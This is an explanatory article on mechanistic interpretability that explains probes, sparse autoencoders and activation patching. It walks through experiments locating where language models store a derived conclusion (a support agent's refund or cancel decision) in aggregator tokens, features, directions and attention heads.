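# Where a Concept's Causal Effect Lies in a Neural Network: Single Features, Groups of Features and Shared Directions

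## How a language model carries information, and how researchers read or change it

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. To do this, it turns the text into long lists of numbers, called activations, which anyone with full access to the model can record or overwrite while it runs. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability do both to explain how a model arrives at its output. They look for the activations that reveal a given concept, such as the harmfulness of a request or the truth of a sentence, and for those that change the model's answer when altered, which are not always the same ones.

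Suppose a shop uses a language model as its customer support agent, with the rule that the agent may cancel an order only while its status is "pending". *Models Take Notes at Prefill* (Li, 2026) studies decisions of this kind. The context gives the rule and the order's status, and the model must answer "cancel" or "deny". The right answer is "cancel" if the status is "pending" and "deny" if it is "shipped". The text never states whether the agent may cancel this particular order, so the model has to draw that conclusion from the rule and the status together rather than copy the status word.

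### The residual stream

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The model looks up a vector for each token, its embedding, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, every token position keeps one running vector from the first layer to the last. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call it the residual stream. Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information between positions, and one MLP block (a multilayer perceptron, or small conventional neural network), which works on each position alone. All of them compute their results from the current stream and add those results back into it. At any position, therefore,

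final vector = embedding + sum of all head outputs + sum of all MLP outputs

A last matrix converts the final vector into one number, called a logit, for each vocabulary item, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. In the shop example, the relevant number is the logit of "cancel" minus the logit of "deny".

Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can take out one component's contribution as a vector and measure its effect on that difference. A normalisation step also rescales the stream, so the calculation is slightly more complicated than the formula. Information that a component adds stays in the stream until a later component cancels it. Single coordinates of the stream need not mean anything, because rotating the whole space, and the matrices to match, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Researchers therefore look for concepts along directions. A direction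 is a vector d in activation space, and the projection of the activation x onto it, x·d for a d of length 1, measures how strongly the concept is present. A few directions together span a low-rank subspace, which has far fewer dimensions than the full stream.

That width runs from hundreds of dimensions in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. A single head often works with only 64 or 128 dimensions, so different heads can write to separate subspaces without interfering. But the stream is still crowded. Elhage and colleagues point out that an MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons that have written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by a hundred to one.

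### Attention heads and the key/value cache

An attention head multiplies each token's vector x by three matrices to get a query, a key and a value. In the gloss of *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026), the query stands for the information a token needs, the key for what a token offers, and the value for the content it contributes. The head compares the query at position i with the keys at position i and all earlier positions, and softmax turns the matches into weights A that add up to 1. What the head then adds to the stream is

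output at i = W_O × (sum over positions j of A_ij × v_j)

where v_j is the value at position j and W_O is the head's output matrix. Queries and keys settle where the information comes from. Values and the output matrix settle what arrives and in which direction. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two operations are separable, which later allows a researcher to ask of a head whether it attends to the right token and, independently, whether what it brings back matters.

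A language model generates text in two phases, prefill and decode (*TokenGate*, 2026). In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt and stores the keys and values of every token at every layer in the key/value cache. In decode, it produces one token per step, computing attention against the cache and adding the new token's own keys and values. During decode, earlier text can influence a new token only through the cache, because the model doesn't keep the earlier residual streams.

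Attention only reaches backwards, so if someone changes the status of a shop's order from "pending" to "shipped", the keys and values before that word stay the same (Li measured a deviation of 0.0). Those of every later token may change, because each of them could attend to the status. A full stop or newline after the status line can therefore hold the model's conclusion about the order in its own keys and values, separately from those cached for the status word. Tokens where a model gathers earlier information in this way are called aggregator tokens.

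### Linear probes and AUC

The simplest way to find out whether an activation holds a concept is to fit a classifier to it. The researcher collects activations x from many prompts, labels each prompt (may cancel, may not cancel), and finds the weights w and offset b for which

p = sigmoid(w·x + b)

best predicts the labels, where the sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) cites Alain and Bengio's work of 2017 as an early influential use of such classifiers, which the two called probes. If the probe succeeds on prompts it has not seen, the concept is decodable from that activation.

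Researchers deliberately restrict the probe to a linear formula because a very flexible classifier might learn to solve the shop's problem by itself from the rule and the status, and they would then learn little about the model from its success. But a linear probe can fail even when the information is present. The survey describes work in which a non-linear probe recovered sentence structure more accurately than comparable linear ones across several languages.

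The usual score for such a detector is AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen prompt in which the agent may cancel above a randomly chosen prompt in which it may not. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and an AUC of 1.0 means that every prompt of the first kind scores above every prompt of the second. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a quantity that rises from 0.1 to 0.2 when the conclusion changes has the same AUC of 1.0 as one that rises from 0 to 50, although the second might affect the rest of the computation far more.

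A probe's accuracy or AUC does not show that the model depends on what the probe finds. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes this point in its definition of the field, under which an ordinary probe is only descriptive and contributes to a mechanistic account once someone uses its direction to intervene. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction in the terms of causal inference. A probe measures association, such as whether an activation varies with refusal. Even a highly accurate probe cannot show whether changing the activation would change refusal, because an earlier computation could affect both by separate routes.

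### Sparse autoencoders

A probe finds only the concept that someone thought to label. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second, much smaller network that researchers train on a model's activations, without labels, to break each activation into reusable parts. In the notation of Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, lightly adapted, it has an encoder and a decoder:

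f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The vector f is the sparse code, in which nearly all entries are zero for any given input, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Written out feature by feature, as in Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, the activation becomes

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b_dec + ε

where each v_i is a column of the decoder matrix and ε = x − x̂ is the reconstruction error. Training makes ε small while penalising the total activity in f. Some designs replace the penalty with a hard limit: Li's autoencoder has about 16,000 features and allows 32 of them to be active at once.

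The dictionary contains more directions v_i than the activation has dimensions. It has 64 times as many in the autoencoders that Marks and colleagues trained for a small model, and 8 times as many in the existing ones they used for a larger model. The reason for the extra directions is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model represents far more concepts than its stream has dimensions by letting their directions overlap slightly. This works tolerably as long as only a few concepts are active at a time. If so, the dictionary needs more directions than dimensions to give each concept its own entry.

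A feature's encoder determines when it fires, and so how well it detects a concept, while its decoder direction v_i determines what it adds to the stream, and so what any change to the feature can do. The training objective does not measure how much either affects the model's answer.

The error term is also a reason for caution. Li reports that about a thousandth of the variance went unexplained, but the autoencoder used in *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) on a layer of Google's Gemma-2-9B had a normalised error of 0.21. Marks and colleagues found that deleting the residual-stream error terms severely disrupted the model, so those terms contained information the model needed.

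### Changing an activation

An intervention sets a quantity inside the model to a new value and lets the rest of the model run as usual. Its causal effect is the resulting change in the output. The main kinds of intervention differ in the new value they use.

| Intervention | What the researcher does | In the shop example |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Sets a component's output or a feature to 0; for a feature, x becomes x − f_i v_i | Delete one head's contribution at the last token |
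| Mean ablation | Sets it to its average over many prompts | Replace that contribution with a typical one |
| Clamping a feature | Fixes f_i at a chosen level c; x becomes x + (c − f_i)v_i | Hold a "may cancel" feature at its "pending" level while the prompt says "shipped" |
| Patching | Copies the value from a run on another prompt | Move a full stop's activation from the "pending" run into the "shipped" run |
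| Projecting out a direction | Removes everything along d (of length 1); x becomes x − (x·d)d | Erase the direction that separates the two conclusions |

Clamping a feature changes only that feature's contribution to the stream. If twenty other features have decoder directions that partly align with its own, their contributions remain. Projecting out d removes the stream's entire component along d, whichever features contributed to it.

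Ablation is imprecise. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) note that zero has no special meaning as an activation value, and they consider replacing an activation with its mean slightly more principled. They generally prefer patching because it changes only what differs between two prompts. For example, deleting an activation in "The Colosseum is in" could disrupt how the model represents the language, the topic or the landmark. Patching in the activation from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark.

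The choice of the second prompt can substantially change the measured effect. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) patched the MLP blocks of GPT-2 XL on factual questions, replacing the subject with either random noise or a similar subject in the corrupted run. The peak effect was two to five times higher with noise. They suspect that noise pushes the model into internal states that don't occur in normal use, and they recommend using a similar subject instead.

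### Recovery, sufficiency and necessity

To compare interventions, researchers need a common scale. Zhang and Nanda use three runs: a clean one ("pending"), a corrupted one ("shipped"), and a patched one, which is the corrupted run with some activation from the clean run copied in. If LD is the logit difference between "cancel" and "deny", then

recovery = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

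A recovery of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it reproduced the full change. If the clean run gives +6, the corrupted run −2 and the patched run 0, recovery is 2/8, or 0.25, and the two candidate answers are tied. Recovery measures how far the patch moved the output from the corrupted run's value toward the clean run's, so it does not by itself show whether the model's choice flipped. Recovery can also be slightly below 0 or above 1.

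Researchers prefer to base the metric on logit difference because components add to it almost linearly. By contrast, Heimersheim and Nanda note that the same 2-logit increase can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Logit difference can also mislead, because a patch that merely damages the model will lower the wrong answer's logit and can look like a partial success. They advise checking the logits of the right and wrong answers separately.

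Copying clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether they are sufficient to produce the effect. Copying corrupted activations into a clean run, or ablating the clean ones, tests whether the clean activations are necessary. Neither result implies the other, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with two imaginary circuits. In the first, two heads both carry "may cancel" to the last token, and either alone is enough (an OR gate, the simplest case of redundancy). Patching one clean head into the "shipped" run produces "cancel", so each head is sufficient. Removing one from the "pending" run changes nothing, because the other still carries the information, so neither is necessary. In the second circuit, the model needs both heads (an AND gate), so removing either one breaks the answer, while patching in only one has no effect. A researcher who ran only removals would miss both heads of the OR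 gate, and one who ran only insertions would miss both heads of the AND gate.

An activation can also be sufficient to restore the answer even if it only passes the result along, because an activation late in the model already contains the results of all the earlier computation that feeds into it. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore calls for evidence that patching restores the behaviour, that ablation destroys it and that the effect holds on new examples. It warns that single patches are misleading when there are several redundant circuits or when the behaviour depends on a subspace spread over many activations.

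### Encoded and used

Well before sparse autoencoders became popular, probing researchers distinguished the information a model encodes from the information it uses. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) studied BERT, a model that predicts words from the text on both sides. They fitted linear probes for a grammatical property, projected out the directions the probes found, and repeated this until no linear probe could do better than guessing the most common label. Then they checked whether BERT could still predict words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

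A probe could tell whether a word began a phrase 85 per cent of the time, against 59 per cent for always giving the more common answer. Removing that information left word prediction accuracy almost unchanged, at 94.2 per cent compared with 94.0 before. Removing fine-grained parts of speech cut it from 94 to 12 per cent. Part of that drop came from the number of directions removed, 585, since removing 585 random directions lowered accuracy to 56 per cent. The phrase result is also limited, because when BERT had to predict words hidden from it, removing information about where phrases begin lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points and removing information about where they end lowered it by 1.5, and earlier layers may have used both. Across the six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate with the damage caused by removal. Li's experiments show the same gap in a single sparse autoencoder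 feature, which separates two conclusions with an AUC of 1.0 but recovers roughly none of the decision when clamped alone.

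## One conclusion traced from where it is stored to the answer

Li found that feature in a longer series of experiments, which trace one conclusion through several open models, from the tokens that store it to the attention heads that carry it into the answer. The main prompt again makes the model a shop's support agent. A line near the top, which Li calls the field, gives the customer's account role as either "verified_admin" or "suspended_user". An access rule further down sets which role can get a refund, and after it come thirty filler rules on matters such as confirming a customer's identity. The customer asks for a refund, and the model must either carry out the request or escalate it. The prompt is about 958 tokens long, and the account role takes up two of them.

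Li replaced the cached keys and values of those two tokens with the ones for the other role and left the rest of the cache alone. The models kept acting on the old role. In most of them, the role's own entries drove under 1 per cent of the decision, although on Mistral-7B they recovered 14 per cent of it. Recomputing everything after the role as well recovered 100 per cent, but that result was almost guaranteed because this amounts to processing the whole prompt again.

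The result also held for questions that needed two lookups and for prompts in loose conversational language, where the role's own entries recovered between −0.01 and 0.05. It was weaker when the model only had to look up an attribute and repeat it with little change. In those cases the field's own entries recovered 0.25 to 0.63, so Li limits the claim to conclusions that the model derives.

### Changing the conclusion without changing the field

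Swapping the role changes both the role and what follows from it, so if the later tokens carry the difference, they could be carrying a copy of the role. Li therefore wrote a second version of the rule, with a slot for the role that triggers escalation. Changing that one word reverses the right answer while the field stays identical.

| | Rule escalates "verified_admin" | Rule escalates "suspended_user" |
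|---|---|---|
| Account is "verified_admin" | Escalate | Carry out |
| Account is "suspended_user" | Carry out | Escalate |

Two prompts from the same row differ in only one token, the rule word. Their caches are identical before that token, so they can differ only at the rule word and the tokens after it. Li copied each of these two parts separately from one run into the other. On Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, copying the rule word's own keys and values recovered −0.007, −0.007 and 0.007 of the flip, while copying those of the later tokens recovered 1.004, 1.009 and 0.998. The results for Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B were the same to within a hundredth. The models therefore choose an action using information stored at the later tokens and make almost no direct use of the rule word.

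The later tokens may still have recorded the rule word and not the conclusion, because the two change together within a row. Across all four cells of the two-by-two design, however, neither the role nor the rule word alone predicts the right action, since each goes with "escalate" half the time. A linear probe given only the two words side by side would therefore fail. Li's probes recovered the conclusion from a delimiter token after the rule. They also recovered the role from that token, so Li does not rely on probes to settle whether the answer depends on the role or the conclusion.

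The probes could first decode the conclusion at the delimiter about 31 to 39 per cent of the way through the layers. To find when the preference for an action at the last token reached its final sign, Li used the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to an intermediate state as if no layers remained. This happened only at 73 to 77 per cent. On Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, the two points are roughly layers 10 and 23. The gap was narrower on Gemma-2-9B (26 and 48 per cent) and Mistral-7B (19 and 47 per cent), but the conclusion still became decodable first.

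### How few tokens carry it

Li then ranked the later positions by how much each one recovered when copied alone, and copied the best ones together. The top 8 recovered 0.78 on Qwen3-8B, 0.74 on Qwen3-4B and 0.79 on Llama-3.1-8B, and the top 16 recovered 0.86 to 0.92. Eight random later positions recovered at most 0.035. In the example Li describes, the strongest positions were the punctuation at the end of the access rule and some tokens in the answer-format instruction. That instruction comes almost at the end of the prompt, so its tokens may partly hold a decision the model has already begun to make.

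On Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, the top 8 positions recovered even more, 0.96 and 0.94. But eight random positions recovered 0.48 and 0.53, so the conclusion is unlikely to be stored only at a few special tokens. Li attributes the higher random figure to the task, since Qwen and Llama chose a tool call while Gemma and Mistral answered "cancel" or "deny". Because the models differed along with the tasks, these results can't show which caused the increase. They do show redundancy, because Gemma's 0.96 and 0.48 add up to well over 1, so different sets of tokens can each supply much of the same flip.

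A later experiment shows that the top 8 positions can carry a conclusion even when recomputing them alone is far from enough to produce it. Mao, Mackey and Lin (2026), in *Contiguity, Not Importance*, edited an alias in a text of about 5,000 tokens, where the alias determined which row of an unchanged lookup table held the answer. They ranked the later positions by the effect of copying them, much as Li did. When the states at the top 8 were copied from a correct run, they recovered 0.92 to 0.97 on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B. When the model instead recomputed those eight positions with the outdated cache around them, they recovered 0.21 on Llama and about 0.01 on the other two. A copied state already includes the results of computation at other tokens in the correct run, whereas a recomputed state depends on the outdated cache.

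Mao and colleagues also cast doubt on the special role of delimiters. When they refreshed the edited words and recomputed the 32 nearest delimiter-like tokens, recovery was 0.13 on Llama and about 0.01 elsewhere, compared with 0.94 to 1.01 for the 32 tokens directly after the edit. Recomputation would disadvantage any scattered set of tokens, so those figures alone are weak evidence about storage. But in their diagnostics, they also found most of the positive effect on content words that the delimiter rule skips. In a lookup task, the result may simply be stored in the table row.

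How much punctuation matters seems to depend heavily on the model. Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, trained GPT-2, a DeepSeek model and a Gemma model to answer small logic puzzles. At one layer, they then set either the full stops and question marks to zero or everything except them. Punctuation was both necessary and sufficient in five of GPT-2's twelve layers, one of DeepSeek's 24 and none of Gemma's. The GPT-2 figure probably overstates the role of punctuation, because the puzzles end in a question mark, and in late layers the last token of a prompt can be expected to hold the answer whatever that token is. Zeroing nearly every token is also a far cruder intervention than Li's copying, so the Gemma result does not contradict Li's on Gemma-2-9B. It is still a reason to use "aggregator token" for what a token does in a given prompt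 rather than for a kind of punctuation.

Other methods support the broader claim that later tokens keep something derived from earlier text. In *Compute Globally, Materialize Locally*, Cai and Cai (2026) had a model read that register S is online and later that register M mirrors S. They then withheld the cache entries for the first statement and asked about M. On Qwen3-8B, changing the withheld statement changed the answer in 99 pairs, and in all 99 the answer agreed with the changed statement. This count excludes pairs in which the answer stayed the same. In a replication, the answer changed in only 131 of 256 pairs.

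Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran a less artificial test in *Positions Are Not Facts*. They gave three models chains of facts, then updates to those facts, and asked what had been true before. Qwen3-4B answered 74 per cent of these historical questions correctly when the outdated records were hidden but the later tokens' states were left intact. It answered 33 per cent correctly after recomputing those states without access to the old records, with token positions unchanged. Across the three models, recomputing the states lowered accuracy by 20 to 41 percentage points.

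Cai and Cai also found the gap between encoded and used information at the level of tokens. As in Li's design, neither of two earlier facts was enough to give the answer by itself. They worded the later statement in sixteen ways, from "mirrors" to "was written from". A linear probe recovered the state from that statement's tokens with an accuracy of 0.99 to 1.00 under every wording, while the models answered correctly between 39 and 98 per cent of the time.

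### Which features carry it

Li ran the experiments inside the token mainly on Llama-3.1-8B and trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's residual stream at layer 14. All of these experiments use 12 instances of the two-by-two task, and the feature results come only from this autoencoder.

At the aggregator token, two features separated "escalate" from "carry out" with an AUC of 1.00, and about five scored above 0.95. The field was balanced, so none of them could succeed by detecting the account role. Li then clamped features in runs with one conclusion to their level under the other. Clamping the best detector alone recovered about 0, as did clamping random features. The top 3 features together recovered 0.30, the top 10 recovered 0.50 and the top 30 recovered 0.54. The reverse test, which measures how much the decision depends on these features, gave 0.30 to 0.33.

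Twelve instances are probably enough to distinguish 0.30 from 0, but the difference between 0.50 and 0.54 could be noise. The cumulative figures also don't show how the effect is divided among the features. Going from one feature to three adds 0.30, and either of the two added features could account for nearly all of that. Li's result therefore clearly shows that the feature that best reveals the conclusion is not the one that moves the answer, but it is less clear whether some other single feature might.

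The autoencoder allows at most 32 active features, so the codes of two runs can differ in at most 64 places. Clamping 30 well-chosen features therefore comes close to exchanging the whole code. The results for 3 and 10 features are better evidence of how widely the effect is spread.

### One direction, and the most that one token can do

Li also tested whether the conclusion lies along a single direction. The simplest candidate is the difference of means, which is the average activation when the right action is "escalate" minus the average when it is "carry out". Li computed it at the aggregator token, balanced the two account roles, and tested it each time on a scenario left out of the calculation. With d for this direction (of length 1), the intervention was

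x_patched = x_corrupted + ((x_clean − x_corrupted)·d) d

which moves the corrupted run's activation to the clean run's value along d and changes nothing else. On Llama-3.1-8B at layers 12 to 14 this recovered 0.22 to 0.23 of the decision. A random direction recovered 0.01. The direction of a logistic probe recovered only 0.02, because a probe looks for the cleanest separation between two groups and not for the largest shift. The balancing matters here too: averaged over both roles, the two rule words occur equally often on each side, so d should not simply encode the rule word.

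Removing the direction had less effect than inserting it. When Li projected d out of a clean run, the decision fell by only about 0.17. Li takes this as a sign of redundancy, which could have two sources. The token's activation may also hold the conclusion in other directions, and other tokens hold it as well.

The recovery of 0.22 is less modest than it looks, because Li reports that the direction reaches about 39 per cent of the effect of copying the token's entire residual stream. Copying the entire stream would therefore recover about 0.57 (0.22 / 0.39), which is the benchmark for any intervention at that token and layer. The remaining 0.43 of the full effect must travel through other tokens, or through what the model has already passed on by that layer.

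The feature results can be compared with the same benchmark because they come from the same model and the aggregator token's residual stream, and layer 14 is within the range of the direction experiment. The comparison is slightly imprecise because the 39 per cent is a rounded figure for layers 12 to 14 together. It also assumes that Li clamped the features at only one token. If Li clamped them at several, the benchmark would be higher and the features' shares of it smaller.

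| Change at the aggregator token (Llama-3.1-8B) | Recovery | Share of the whole-token effect |
|---|---|---|
| Feature that best detects the conclusion | about 0 | about 0% |
| Top 3 features | 0.30 | 53% |
| Top 10 features | 0.50 | 88% |
| Top 30 features | 0.54 | 95% |
| Logistic probe's direction | 0.02 | 4% |
| Difference-of-means direction | 0.22 | 39% |
| Entire residual stream | about 0.57 | 100% |

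On this reading, the 30 features reproduce nearly everything that the token can contribute, leaving little for the other features or the reconstruction error to explain. Three features account for about half. Li reasonably describes the effect as spread over some 10 to 30 features, but a good part of the shortfall from 1.0 comes from the other tokens rather than from further features at this one. The benchmark is not a strict upper limit, because some parts of the difference between the two runs may push the answer the wrong way, and an intervention that left those parts out could have a larger effect than the full copy.

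The evidence for a shared direction is weaker outside Llama. On Gemma-2-9B, the direction recovered 0.10, which is 16 per cent of the 0.61 recovered by the whole token. On Mistral-7B, it recovered 0.07 out of 0.36, or 19 per cent. Random directions recovered 0.00 on both models, which suggests that the effect is real but small.

On Qwen3-8B the recovery was close to zero. Li attributes this to the model favoring its answer so strongly that one direction at one token makes little relative difference. Its two runs lie about 22 logits apart, compared with about 4 where the recovery was 0.22. The arithmetic is consistent with this explanation, since a recovery of 0.22 on a gap of 4 logits is a shift of about 0.9, which on a gap of 22 would be a recovery of only 0.04. But the recovery would also be near zero if the model stored the conclusion without any common direction, so the Qwen result cannot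 count as a replication.

### Heads that write the conclusion and heads that read it

The aggregator token is the same word, with the same embedding, in both runs, so any difference in its residual stream must come from the layers and can be split exactly into their contributions. Li added up the contributions of the attention heads and the MLP blocks to the difference between the two conclusions, and attention accounted for 42 to 92 per cent of it, depending on the model and layer.

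| Model | Attention's share of the writing | Writing heads, patched at one token | Twelve reading heads | Aggregator tokens swapped | Other later tokens swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.60–0.62 | 0.28 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.44–0.56 | 0.08 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.82–0.92 | 0.24 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.42–0.66 | 0.11 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.30 |

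Attention had to be involved, because nothing else moves information from the rule to a later token. The MLP share reflects how the model then processes that information at that token, such as by combining the role with the rule. On Qwen and Mistral, this share is about as large as attention's. The shares measure how much each kind of block adds to the difference, not how much the answer depends on it, so an MLP block could add a small vector that has a large effect on later heads.

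Li ranked individual heads by direct attribution, an estimate of how much each head's output contributes, and then patched the outputs of the highest-ranked ones to measure their causal effect. At the aggregator token, the top writing heads recovered between 0.08 and 0.28 of the decision. At the last token, where the model chooses its action, a few heads recovered much more. On Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, the best reading head recovered 0.19 alone, the top 3 recovered 0.45, the top 5 0.59, the top 8 0.70 and the top 12 0.78. In every family, the top 12 recovered between 0.72 and 0.82, while 12 random heads recovered about 0.

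The strongest reading heads sit in late layers (layer 26 on Llama, Qwen and Gemma, and layer 20 on Mistral) and direct 31 to 47 per cent of their attention from the last token to the aggregator. This fits the idea that they fetch the stored conclusion. It also fits the results on Qwen3-8B, where the reading heads recover as much as on Llama even though the direction experiment found almost nothing.

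Li sums up the pattern as "distributed write, concentrated read", although the two sets of figures have different upper limits because the patches to the writing heads reached only one of the tokens that store the conclusion. The claim about reading is better supported, since it holds at a similar strength in all four families. Still, no single reading head dominates, and the remaining 0.2 or so of the decision comes through some other route.

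### Testing the whole chain

Showing that several parts each have an effect does not establish that together they make up the mechanism. Li therefore finished with causal scrubbing, which starts from a hypothesis about which internal states are interchangeable and then swaps them. Here the hypothesis is that the decision depends only on the conclusion stored at the aggregator tokens. If so, replacing their states with those from any prompt with the same conclusion, even one worded differently, should not change the answer.

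Li replaced the states of all the later tokens with those from a donor prompt, a different prompt in the same scenario that led to the same conclusion, and the decision moved by only 0.02 to 0.04 of the gap between the two actions. Any other information in those states about the particular role or rule therefore had very little influence on the choice. The later tokens could still hold copies of both words, since the donor prompt would supply a matching pair, but the direction experiment makes it unlikely that such copies alone explain the result on Llama.

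Li then replaced the aggregator tokens with those from a prompt with the opposite conclusion, which moved the decision 0.68 to 0.82 of the way to the other action. Swapping the remaining later tokens instead moved it 0.18 to 0.32 of the way. The two effects add up to almost exactly 1 in each of the four models, so about a fifth to a third of the effect on the decision comes from tokens outside the set that Li identified as the store. Li's claim in the main text that the stored conclusion alone governs the decision, and that replacing everything else leaves it unchanged, is therefore too strong.

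## Theory: why a perfect detector can have almost no causal effect

In Li's experiments, the feature that best revealed the conclusion had an AUC of 1.00 but a recovery of about 0. This is possible because a feature's AUC depends on how its encoder ranks the prompts, while its causal effect depends on how much its activation changes, where its decoder direction points and how later layers process the result.

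### What AUC leaves out

Take the shop's support agent again, and let y be the logit of "cancel" minus the logit of "deny". If x is the residual stream at one token, then for small changes

change in y ≈ g · (change in x)

where g is the gradient, a vector that gives the sensitivity of y to each coordinate of x. It sums up what all the later components read from that token. Clamping feature i from its "shipped" level to its "pending" level changes x by Δf_i v_i, so

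effect of feature i ≈ Δf_i × (v_i · g)

AUC depends only on the order of the activations, not on their size or on the decoder direction v_i. A feature whose activation jumps from 0 to 50 has no first-order effect if v_i is at right angles to g.

Suppose y is +2 when the order is "pending" and −2 when it is "shipped", a gap of 4 points. Twenty features each separate the two cases perfectly, and each has an effect of 0.2. Clamping one in the "shipped" run moves y from −2 to −1.8, a recovery of 0.05. Clamping ten brings y to 0, where the two answers are tied and recovery is 0.5. Clamping an eleventh flips the answer. A researcher who clamped the features one at a time and looked only at the chosen word would find no effect in any of the twenty tests, although the features together produce the entire 4-point gap.

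The number of features needed for a flip depends on where zero lies in the gap. If the runs gave +3 and −1, six features would turn "deny" into "cancel", but turning "cancel" into "deny" would take sixteen. Recovery doesn't depend on where zero lies because it measures distance along the gap.

Equal shares are a simplification. Li's top three features recovered 0.30, while three shares of one twentieth each would total 0.15. AUC can't identify the features with larger shares because all twenty score 1.0.

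Features that fire together on a narrow set of test prompts may behave quite differently on other text. This could explain why an autoencoder seems to use twenty features for one conclusion, even though its training favours sparse codes and one feature would do. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, gives the example of a neuron that detects geography terms and another that detects political terms, both of which activate a component that predicts country names. On some narrow sets of text, the two neurons are almost interchangeable. In the same way, a dozen similar prompts about refunds could make many features with different meanings look like perfect detectors of the same conclusion.

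### The best detector and the signal direction

A linear probe can use any direction in activation space, but the best probe usually doesn't point along the signal. The standard explanation comes from brain imaging, where Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, warned researchers not to treat a classifier's weights as a map of where the brain carries a signal. Their extreme example is a surgeon who relies on such weights to decide where to cut.

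Write the activation as

x = a s + ε

where s is the concept (½ for "pending", −½ for "shipped"), a is the signal pattern, meaning the vector by which x moves when the concept changes, and ε is everything else that varies, with covariance matrix Σ. A detector w gives each prompt the score w·x. The average scores of the two groups differ by w·a, and the noise gives the scores a variance of wᵀΣw. The best detector makes the first large compared with the second, so it maximises

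(w·a)² / (wᵀΣw)

Setting the derivative to zero gives (w·a) Σw = (wᵀΣw) a. The two bracketed terms are single numbers and only affect the length of w. Σw must therefore point along a, which means that

w ∝ Σ⁻¹a

The detector points along the signal if the noise is equally strong in every direction, but generally not otherwise.

For example, let a be (1, 0), and let the noise have variance 1 in both coordinates and a correlation of 0.9 between them. Then w ∝ (1, −0.9). The second coordinate carries no signal, but its noise is close to the first one's, so subtracting 0.9 times the second coordinate removes most of the noise. This reduces the variance from 1 to 0.19 and, if the noise is Gaussian, raises the AUC from 0.76 to 0.95. Suppose the later layers respond only to the first coordinate. A push of length 1 moves that coordinate by 1 if it is along a, but by only 0.74 if it is along w. The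 effect of pushing along w can be far smaller when there are thousands of coordinates to use for cancelling noise.

In one of Haufe and colleagues' own examples, the ideal weights are (1, 2), so the channel with no information about the condition gets twice the weight of the channel that has it. They also show how to recover a detector's pattern from its weights. For a single detector, this means multiplying w by the covariance matrix of the data. In the example above, the result is (0.44, 0), so the second coordinate is not part of the pattern.

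The difference of means estimates the same pattern directly. If ε has the same average in both groups, it cancels out and leaves a. This fits Li's finding that the difference-of-means direction recovered 0.22 of the decision, while a logistic probe's direction recovered only 0.02.

The two directions are also far apart in larger samples of probes. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compares them for 150 probes, which cover 25 tasks and three layers in each of two models. The median cosine between a probe's weights and its pattern was 0.30 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 on Qwen 2.5 7B. The pattern and the difference of means had a median cosine of 0.99, but that is close to an algebraic identity. The weights also changed more than the pattern did when the training questions changed. Each probe was trained five times, and the median cosine between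 its two least similar runs was 0.82 to 0.84 for the weights and 0.99 for the pattern.

However, this mathematics describes how activations vary between prompts, not how the later layers respond to them. Whether the signal direction steers better than the detector is therefore an empirical question. For a push of fixed length, the most effective direction is g itself. If the later layers had learned to cancel the same noise as the probe, g would be (1, −0.9), and in the example a push along the detector would have an effect of 1.35, compared with 1 along the signal.

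Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?*, tested this with a family of directions

w_k ∝ (Σ + kI)⁻¹ Δμ

where Δμ is the difference of means and I is the identity matrix. A small k gives a direction close to the best detector, and a very large k gives Δμ. They used each direction both to detect a concept and to steer three models towards it, and compared the steering effects at a strength that changed the predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount.

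Detection worked best when k was near the average variance within a class, with an AUC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for Δμ. The best directions for steering were much closer to Δμ. For truthfulness, the best detector moved the margin between true and false answers only 21 to 64 per cent as far as Δμ did. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept (truthfulness or sentiment), the best steering direction was at least as close to Δμ as the best detecting direction.

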